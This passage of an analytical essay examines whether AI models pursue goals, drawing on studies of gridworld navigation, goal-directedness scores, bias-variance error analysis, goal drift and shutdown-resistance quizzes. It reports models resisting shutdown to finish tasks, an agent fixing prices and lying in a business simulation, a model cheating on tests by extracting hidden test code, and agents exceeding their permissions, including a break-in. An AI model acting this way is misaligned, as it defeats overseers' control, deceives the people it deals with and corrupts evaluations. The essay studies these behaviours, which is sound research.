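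Another of their tests suggests that the character's preferences can affect text that the character isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, who would ask for help with a probability problem if a coin landed heads and with a mass poisoning if it landed tails. The model had to continue the message from the point where the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the same network before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

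One explanation is that the network has its own preferences and uses the character as a mask. Researchers call this the shoggoth view, after a fictional alien creature. Another is that the network only runs the character, as an operating system runs a program, and some of the character's traits leak into other text. Both explain the coin, but they differ about extreme situations, where a shoggoth might stop playing the character and pursue something else. So far, text outside conversations gives the shoggoth view little support. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with what looked like the rest of a computer file.

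The network could also fall in between, by learning when to switch characters. Suppose it can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might write as Alice until someone mentions the Games and then switch to Bob. Bob doesn't know about them, so neither character lies, yet the system reliably withholds the information. We would predict this behaviour better by describing the system than by studying either character.

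Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle which view is right. In the *persona selection model*, a summary of the work, Anthropic says it is confident that characters are an important part of how its assistants behave, but less sure that post-training adds no other goals.

### Goals in the model

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether beliefs and desires best explain what a model does. This is Dennett's standard, and it doesn't require a character. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, come closest to meeting it. They break a job into parts, write the code, test it and try something else when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes certain things about the code and wants to do what the user asked.

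Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give a separate argument in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*. They start from the idea that a language model, like a photocopier or a printing press, passes on content that people created. This could explain how even new sentences get their meaning, but it has trouble explaining how a name that a model makes up for a new thing refers to that thing. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, we could say that it meant the name to refer to the thing. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a model has some intentions when it uses words, not what else it pursues.

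A more serious difficulty for both arguments is that a small change to a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to find one goal behind all its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another wrote. The second is that the model may have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it writes varies because it doesn't always write what it believes.

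Saying that a model's goal is to please the user is risky, because nearly any reply might please somebody. The claim would have to yield a prediction that could fail, such as that the model will agree with a user's mistake even when instructed to correct mistakes. Treating each conversation as a separate agent is more useful for prediction, since we can usually read the goal in the prompt. But that agent has only a goal that someone else gave it and carries nothing over from earlier sessions, and its habits from training may conflict with its instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about desires inconclusive.

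They also suggest that questions about representation are primarily about the network, while questions about action are about the chatbot built on it. We can apply this division to the grid. The prompt supplies the goal, so we can observe how well the whole system pursues it, then look inside the network for information about the route.

### Walls, mirrors and keys

For *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues set this task for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. They gave the model each grid as rows of symbols and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. Before each move, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned briefly in writing and chose a direction. The model tried each of the 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes with no loops.

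The researchers counted a move as right if it lay on a shortest route. The model got every move right on open floors, but so would a simple rule that always moves closer to G. The mazes are a better test, because only one of the four directions is right at any point and it often leads away from G. The model chose correctly in the mazes 66.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell as the grids got larger.

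Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed their rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The CoinRun agent's habit of going right would have failed if someone had turned the level round, so the model must have been responding to where G was.

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to G, and the model had to fetch a key first. It fetched the key and reached G in all 100 runs. The prompt included the rule that a blocked path means going to the key first, so the model didn't have to work out this intermediate step for itself, even though its behavior looks like planning.

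When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In a third set of grids, two routes to G were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached G slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%), though a gap that small could be due to chance.

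If the model's only goal were to reach G by the shortest route, it should never make a detour for a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt. If so, the network's past interfered with a borrowed goal. But the prompt also included the rule that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door, so the model may have applied that rule too readily. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol, explained just as fully, would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, "it heads for G but is sometimes drawn to keys" predicts the model's moves better than the goal alone.

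### A rough map inside the network

A model that makes a wrong move may not be pursuing G, or it may be pursuing G with a mistaken idea of the grid. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues tried to work out the model's idea of the grid from its internal activity. They recorded this activity just before the model began to reason, then trained a probe to use it, along with a cell's coordinates, to classify the cell as a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position.

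The probe classified roughly 70% of cells correctly. It nearly always marked the goal's true cell as the goal, but often marked neighbouring cells too. When limited to one cell, its guess was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. It was much less reliable about walls. On 11 by 11 grids, a simpler, linear probe was only 39.1% accurate, compared with 75.7% for the main probe, so the network doesn't store the map in a form that is easy to read. Accuracy in recovering the map also fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

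The researchers then worked out the shortest routes on each decoded map and checked the model's moves against them. Suppose G is three cells to the right of the model, but the map places G directly below the model. Moving down would then count as correct on the map, even though it is the wrong move on the real grid.

| Grids | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
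|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls, all sizes | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average across the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. On the largest grids, about 213 of every thousand moves were wrong, and a mistaken map could account for about 128 of those. We would expect mistakes of this kind from a system that was trying to reach G but had a false belief about the grid. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave us a similar check on its mistakes.

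The figure of 57.9% probably overstates how much false beliefs explain. On a map with few walls, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so even a careless move has a fair chance of being right on a slightly wrong map. This may partly explain why the figure is so high for grids with few walls and so low for mazes. We could measure the effect by replacing the model's wrong moves with random wrong moves and counting how many of those would be right on the same maps.

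The table also shows that the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did (86.9% against 82.5% on average). An accurate record of the model's beliefs should have done at least as well as the real grid. When a move was wrong on the map, it was usually right on the real grid. So the probe recovers a blurred version of whatever information the model acts on. Arghal and colleagues reasonably attribute the blurring to having to choose a single cell for the goal and another for the model. When they allowed three or more candidates for each, the maps predicted more moves than the real grid did. But adding candidates also makes a move more likely to be right for at least one of them, so this improvement is hard to interpret.

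They also found some evidence of plans. A probe that predicted the model's next moves all at once got the first move right 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, and 41.5% of the time before. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better before the reasoning, though it got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get all five right about once in a thousand tries, but this is easy to beat because routes often run straight for several cells.

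### Changing the map

In the Sokoban network, researchers could change the plan in one layer and the network would follow the new one. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with pairs of small grids that called for different moves and differed in where the goal or the model was. They ran the model on one grid while replacing some of its internal activity with activity from the other. Doing this in one layer at a time didn't change the model's move in any of 456 runs, but doing it in all layers at once always changed it.

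They conclude that the information is probably spread across many layers, which would explain why a probe can read it from one layer but editing that layer has no effect. That is plausible, but replacing the activity in every layer tells us little about how the model chooses. If we copy everything the network has computed about the other grid, or everything at the point where it is about to answer, we should expect the other grid's answer. The experiments therefore don't show whether the model uses anything like the map the probe found. They support the claim that the model's wrong moves fit false beliefs, but they don't show that those beliefs caused the moves.

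### Using the abilities it has

Ability raises the same problem as belief. A model that fails at a task may not be trying very hard, or may be doing its best. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* scored how well a goal predicts behaviour, so a clumsy system got a low score even if it was doing all it could. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* instead defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use the resources and abilities one has to achieve a given goal. For a goal set by the prompt, Everitt and colleagues calculate

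GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

where R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of choosing at random, and R_able is the result we would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Finding R_able is the difficult part. Everitt and colleagues choose tasks that break down into smaller ones and test the model on each part separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. The researchers first ask the model only to report the height of a single block, and they record its errors. Then they simulate thousands of towers, each time adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks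 that look tallest. The average height of these towers is R_able.

Suppose the blocks are 9, 8 and 7 cm high. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 15 cm, so R_random is 16. Suppose also that when the model only has to report a height, it measures the block four times and takes the average. With errors that small, it would choose the best pair about 97% of the time and the 16 cm tower otherwise, so R_able is 16.97. But when it has to build the tower, it measures each block only once. It then gets the best tower about 80% of the time, the middle one 17% and the worst 3%, so R_actual is 16.77. Its score is

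GD = (16.77 − 16) / (16.97 − 16) = 0.77 / 0.97 ≈ 0.79

If a second model measured only once in both tasks, it would build equally good towers and score 1, meaning fully goal-directed, because its R_able would also be 16.77. The score therefore relies on the assumption that a model tries harder at the small job than at the large one, and it would miss low effort that was equal in both. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption and argue that their results make it plausible, since most models did worse when the same job was part of something larger.

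They used three other tasks. In the first, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks.

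Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring, though the gap was too small to be certain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then took no more and built a poor pair of towers. It evidently had the information that more measurements would help, so a lack of information doesn't explain that failure well.

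The score also distinguished a model's ability from how fully the model used it. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when told which ones to build, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in this combined task, but scored very highly because they made about as many when its parts were tested separately. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by their persistence in rebuilding a tower that kept falling down gave a similar order, except for the Gemini models.

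Long tasks might be harder for a model just because there is more text to keep track of. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Encouragement helped a little. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of R_able.

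These models may still have goals despite their low scores. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to answer briefly and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. People make the same compromise when they save energy on a dull job. The score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. If the Assistant has its own preference for brief answers, a low score may partly reflect how strongly it pursues that preference, which nobody measured.

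### Newer models

These scores are for models from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. Later models may not have the same weaknesses, but the evidence about them is less systematic.

Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which each cell stayed hidden until the model came near it. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and returned to places it had already explored. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, avoided the walls but still backtracked needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning focused on its current position and neglected its earlier moves. The test was informal, but it suggests that "it is trying to reach G" predicts a model's moves less well when the model has to remember the grid than when it can see all of it.

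Coding agents seem to make fuller use of their abilities, since they keep testing and revising their work, although whether they stay consistent over long tasks is a separate question. The block tasks could show only whether a model did too little for its goal. Everitt and colleagues had also warned about models doing too much, since many ethical rules ask us to pursue our goals only up to a point. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. The goal in the prompt was a better guide to this behavior than the idea of Claude as an honest assistant, which would have predicted fair dealing.

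## Long tasks: whether failures point towards a goal or scatter

An agent that runs a business, even a simulated one, has to keep going when its plans fail. If a supplier raises its prices, the agent needs another way to make money. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that being able to finish long tasks like this and "wanting" something are more or less the same fact.

Soares uses "want" in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we probably would if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

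Soares argues that long tasks in the real world run into surprises that nobody could plan for. A system that took up a new target at every surprise wouldn't finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep coming back to the same target. He was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much. The models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, and he expected both to change together.

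If Soares is right, goal descriptions should predict AI systems' behavior better as the systems manage longer tasks. When we block one route, the system should find another, and its results should vary less than the steps it takes to reach them. The claim doesn't tell us which outcome a system will pursue, though Soares expected it to be a mix of things that correlated with success in training. He also expected such a system to treat attempts to shut it down as obstacles. That further assumes that the system's world model covers shutdown, since a chess engine gets around obstacles on the board but has no representation of being unplugged.

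Soares admits that his point is almost a tautology. It is still unclear how much long work requires this kind of persistence from the model itself. A person or a controlling program could split a month's project into hundreds of small jobs and hand them over one at a time, so that the model never has to plan past the current job. Designing a rocket on paper may also bring fewer surprises than launching one. A defender of Soares can answer that something has to keep the work on course, whether that is the model alone or the model together with whoever or whatever assigns the jobs. A system that wants whatever its prompt asks for still wants something in his sense, though it is less worrying than a system with a target of its own.

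### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Soares's claim is mainly about how systems succeed, while *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how they fail. A capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. If its failures go in a different direction on every attempt, no single goal explains them. The title comes from an earlier essay by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who pointed out that people, the most intelligent creatures, are often inconsistent and undermine themselves. He suggested that AI systems might become more like this as they became more intelligent.

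To measure it, Hägele and colleagues give a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much its separate attempts differ from that average. They then define

error-incoherence = variance, summed over all questions / error, summed over all questions

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency between attempts.

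Because this is a ratio, it can rise while a model improves. Imagine a question with two possible answers, where a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0. A small model gets it wrong in 80 of 100 attempts. Its average score is 0.8, so its squared bias is 0.64 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A larger model gets it wrong in only 20.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.64 | 0.04 |
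| Variance | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total error | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 80% |

The larger model makes a quarter as many errors, and its consistent error has almost disappeared. Its answers are no more scattered than before, but its error-incoherence has quadrupled. (For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on the logarithms of probabilities. They report that squared error gave a similar picture.)

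They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models whose internals are public. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. The models also answered questions about topics such as their own survival and whether they would accept changes to their objectives. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times.

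### Longer reasoning and larger models

On every task, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much more scattered. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out others. For example, a long argument may make more of the available answers look plausible than a short one, in which case the scatter would come partly from the questions.

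In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected. Someone who saw only one of those responses might have concluded that the model wanted to survive, or that it didn't mind being switched off.

When the researchers allowed the models more reasoning, every model's errors except Sonnet 4's became slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers averaged. But an agent can't use averaging for actions it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

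The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on easy and hard questions. As the models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. Errors can become both rarer and more consistent if the remaining ones are concentrated on a few questions. If a model gets each of 100 two-option questions wrong one time in ten, 90% of its error is variance. If it then learns to always answer 99 of them correctly but always misses the last, all its error is bias.

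Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. From this, they infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In an accompanying blog post, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

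### What scattered answers say about goals

The blogger RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the experiments can't support this forecast. One of his objections is that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks ability. The small transformers had a large bias because they couldn't follow the right path, not because they were heading somewhere else. Consistent errors on most exam questions also reflect a lack of ability. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it has probably learned the chemistry wrong, and we wouldn't say that it was pursuing that answer.

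Sohl-Dickstein replied that patterns in how error changes with size often hold from toy systems up to very large ones. He trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. This is a reason to expect the pattern of errors to continue as models grow, but it doesn't connect exam errors with goals. The SWE-bench results are more relevant because the model has to act repeatedly to change something.

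RobertM also imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is scattered, but there is so little error that the model could still be very good at pursuing something we don't want. Sohl-Dickstein answers that we would be in a much better position with such a model, because any unintended goal would at least differ between copies of the model and from one time to another. He adds that AI companies work to reduce total error, not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so we can't infer from progress on long tasks what the remaining failures will look like.

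RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree most sharply about deception. RobertM thinks the measure would miss a model that behaved well during tests while hiding an aim of its own. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model would count as biased, since it would consistently bring about a particular outcome we don't want. He is right if the model does so on most attempts at some task in the test, but if it does so rarely, its failures would count mostly as scatter rather than bias.

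For a question with two options, error-incoherence is 1 minus the failure rate. If a model sabotages a task in one attempt out of a hundred, always to the same end, its error-incoherence on that task is 99%. If a second model failed equally often but spread its failures evenly over three different wrong outcomes, the figure would be 99.3%. At a failure rate of 90%, the two figures would be 10% and 40%. The measure therefore helps to tell consistent failures from scattered ones when failures are common, but hardly at all when they are rare. With 30 attempts at the task, there is also only about a one in four chance of seeing the sabotage at all. Researchers worried about rare failures would do better to collect many of them and check whether they lead to the same result.

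Two of the other criticisms are weaker. One commenter calls the main finding obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But in the two-option example, more mistakes mean less error-incoherence, so the finding doesn't follow automatically. Another commenter points out that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent. That matters for games and creative work, but not much for exam questions with one right answer or for SWE-bench, where two quite different repairs of the same fault can pass the same tests.

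David Johnston, in a comment on the critique, gives the best defence of the link to goals. A very capable system with the wrong goal should know the best way to achieve it and use that way every time. The CoinRun agent, for instance, kept going right. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a system isn't competently pursuing the wrong thing. Johnston thinks a fair summary would call the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, and that seems about right.

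The measure also compares separate attempts, while Soares's claim is about what happens within one. An agent that picked a new goal every morning and pursued it persistently all day would score as highly incoherent, even though it would want things in his sense. One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they measured. They hadn't studied whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. Soares's claim about persistence could therefore be true even if Hägele and colleagues are right that failures scatter across attempts.

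### Drifting from an assigned goal

An agent on a long task can also fail by gradually taking up a different goal, which repeated exam questions wouldn't reveal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as managers of a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal, but none contained an order to switch.

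The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of available money that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. After 30 trading quarters, average scores over 20 runs were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Agents drifted much less when the instructions added that the assigned goal was their one and only goal.

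An agent can score low in this test without pursuing its goal. If it invests correctly in the first quarter, it can keep doing so just by copying its earlier trades, as the CoinRun agent could collect coins by going right. To distinguish copying from pursuing the goal, Arike and colleagues told the agents to make money first, as a means to cutting emissions, and to switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. An agent that copied its earlier trades would keep making money instead of switching.

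Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. In 240 runs, it never put new money into the wrong shares, although in the hardest version it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at choosing new ones.

The length of the record didn't seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, the agents generally drifted much less. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless strings, the drift scores rose with the number of such replies. This suggests the agents were copying the pattern of what came before, though most of the correlations behind that conclusion weren't statistically significant.

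Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, none of the models drifted more than slightly over 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several models that had looked reliable in the first test continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

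In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions partway through, replacing profit with low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept making money. At least for Qwen3-235B, "it continues what the record shows" seems a better description than "it stubbornly pursues profit", which this result alone would suggest, because the model took over GPT-4o mini's habits so easily. The better description also gives a reason to check what an agent has been reading before relying on its instructions, which the assigned goal doesn't. When Menon and colleagues tried a simulated emergency room, they found preliminary signs that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

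### Longer tasks and repeated failures

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and agents can now do much longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of software task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports estimates of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test.

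In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

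These results support the part of Soares's claim that concerns persistence. But Lee points out that METR's earlier tasks were well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that depends heavily on judgement. The agents have shown that they can keep returning to a target somebody has clearly stated, which is more limited than having a target of their own.

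Later evidence also shows scatter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents that can solve a task often fail it on repeated attempts, and that smaller models are frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by models from 11 families. A model tended to take the same wrong path on tasks it always failed. Its paths varied most on tasks it sometimes failed, where it went off course gradually rather than through one early mistake. Repeating the same wrong path suggests a lack of ability, while varied paths suggest unreliability, and neither pattern requires a hidden goal to explain it.

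Other recent failures are similar across tasks. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both methods would help the model pass without doing the work as intended. "It is trying to pass the test" predicts them better than "it is trying to do what the user asked", and much better than "it makes random mistakes". METR notes that its own prompts may also have affected how often the model cheated.

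Soares would expect a capable agent to get round obstacles in ways its developers didn't intend. Hägele and colleagues can explain the cheating too, because they predict that consistent errors will dominate if training rewards the wrong thing, and they conclude that developers should worry relatively more about flawed rewards. Later evidence therefore favours Soares's view that agents that manage longer tasks behave more as if they want something. It also fits Hägele and colleagues' view that the most likely wrong goals are close to what training rewarded, but it gives little support to the idea that failures on long tasks will mostly look like accidents.

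The evidence gives less support to Soares's expectation that a persistent agent will treat human restrictions as obstacles. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while the newer and more capable Astra never did. If Sol overstepped equally often on every task, its error-incoherence would be 52%, so the measure would class about half the problem as scatter even though every failure was of the same kind. Astra's result comes from the developer's own test and covers one kind of situation, but it suggests that an agent can get better at difficult work without becoming more likely to exceed its permissions.

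## Shutdown tests and the Hugging Face intrusion: inferring what a model was after

When an agent exceeds its permissions, the record of what it did rarely shows what it was after. Its aim affects what we should expect from it next time and how to prevent a repeat. If a model blocks its own shutdown because its instructions were unclear, clearer instructions should be enough to prevent it, but they shouldn't make much difference if the model was trying to stay in operation. Researchers have tried to infer motives from experiments they could repeat with changes, and from a real break-in they could only study afterwards.

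### Shutdown in the middle of a quiz

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive of the experiments, run by the AI safety organisation Palisade Research. Its researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, each model received a message that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

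At least three goals could explain why a model resisted shutdown in the original experiment. It might have aimed to stay in operation, to finish the quiz, or to follow whichever instruction it treated as most important. In the last case, it would have given less weight to a warning that appeared midway than to the request to solve the problems. Even a 95% rate of resistance therefore does little to show which goal the model had.

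In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) looked for conditions that would distinguish the three goals. They work on interpretability at Google DeepMind and built a similar quiz for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times. The table compares their results with what we would expect from a model that had only one of the goals.

| Version of the quiz | Staying in operation | Finishing the quiz | Following the most important instruction | Gemini complied |
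|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | Resist | Resist | Unclear | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | Resist | Resist | Usually comply | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes precedence | Resist | Resist | Comply | 100% |
| Same, but someone will also wipe and replace the model | Resist | Resist | Comply | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the quiz | Resist | Comply | Comply | 100% |

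Only the third goal fits every row. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the last three versions 500 times each with o3 and o4-mini and saw no resistance. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and that limit applies only to this quiz with this wording.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if Gemini asked for the next problem straight away. Trying to submit the answers early or save them counted as a failure to comply, so the 7% in the first row doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Their measure is stricter than Palisade's, so we can't compare the two sets of percentages directly.

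The third row is also ambiguous because the new instructions changed two things. They said that shutdown took precedence, and they told the model to keep asking for problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing at all, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the model knowing how to comply. The last two rows are better evidence because each changes one thing. If the model wanted to survive, telling it that someone would wipe and replace it should have increased resistance, and moving the shutdown to the end of the quiz should have made no difference.

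Gemini's written reasoning suggests why the original quiz produced so much resistance. When it resisted shutdown despite being told to allow it, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases, it also wrote that the shutdown might be part of the real challenge. In the discussion below the post, one participant still finds the resistance strange, because we wouldn't hide our pen if someone setting a maths quiz told us to let a person take it. One of the researchers replies that an escape room is a closer comparison, because if a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early, most players will assume that they have to find a way round it.

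### Palisade's reply

Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which usually reduced resistance but didn't always eliminate it. According to Thorstad, telling the models to comply with a shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when Palisade specified that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished, and 2% of the time when Palisade added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

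Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied the wording of its instructions and whether they appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The two reports may describe different versions. Palisade suggested survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible causes but added that these "can't be the whole explanation".

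Palisade Research's own explanation is closest to the second goal. According to its *Help keep AI under human control*, current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. Palisade says it never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive, so its disagreement with Rajamanoharan and Nanda is narrower than it first appears. Both sides think the unfinished task partly explains the models' behavior, but they disagree about whether unclear instructions explain the rest.

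If Grok 4 had merely been confused, it should have complied once it knew that shutdown came before the quiz, and it usually didn't. But a strong drive to finish tasks shouldn't nearly vanish because of one more sentence about priorities. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well in their quiz than their own did, so small differences in wording matter. They conclude that the quiz is too sensitive to wording to measure a mild preference for survival, if models have one.

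Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen, on one harmless task. He thinks this is weak evidence about what a future system would do if its actions were leading to a catastrophe. That seems right, but the quiz shows that a model can treat a shutdown as an obstacle without anyone training it to.

### Whether a borrowed goal is reassuring

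Some people discussing Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post don't find the result comforting. They argue that a model, like the robot sent to fetch coffee, doesn't need an innate wish to survive in order to resist shutdown, because it can work out the reason to resist again with each new task. On this view, a model that blocks a shutdown to finish a quiz is already reasoning in the way that worries safety researchers.

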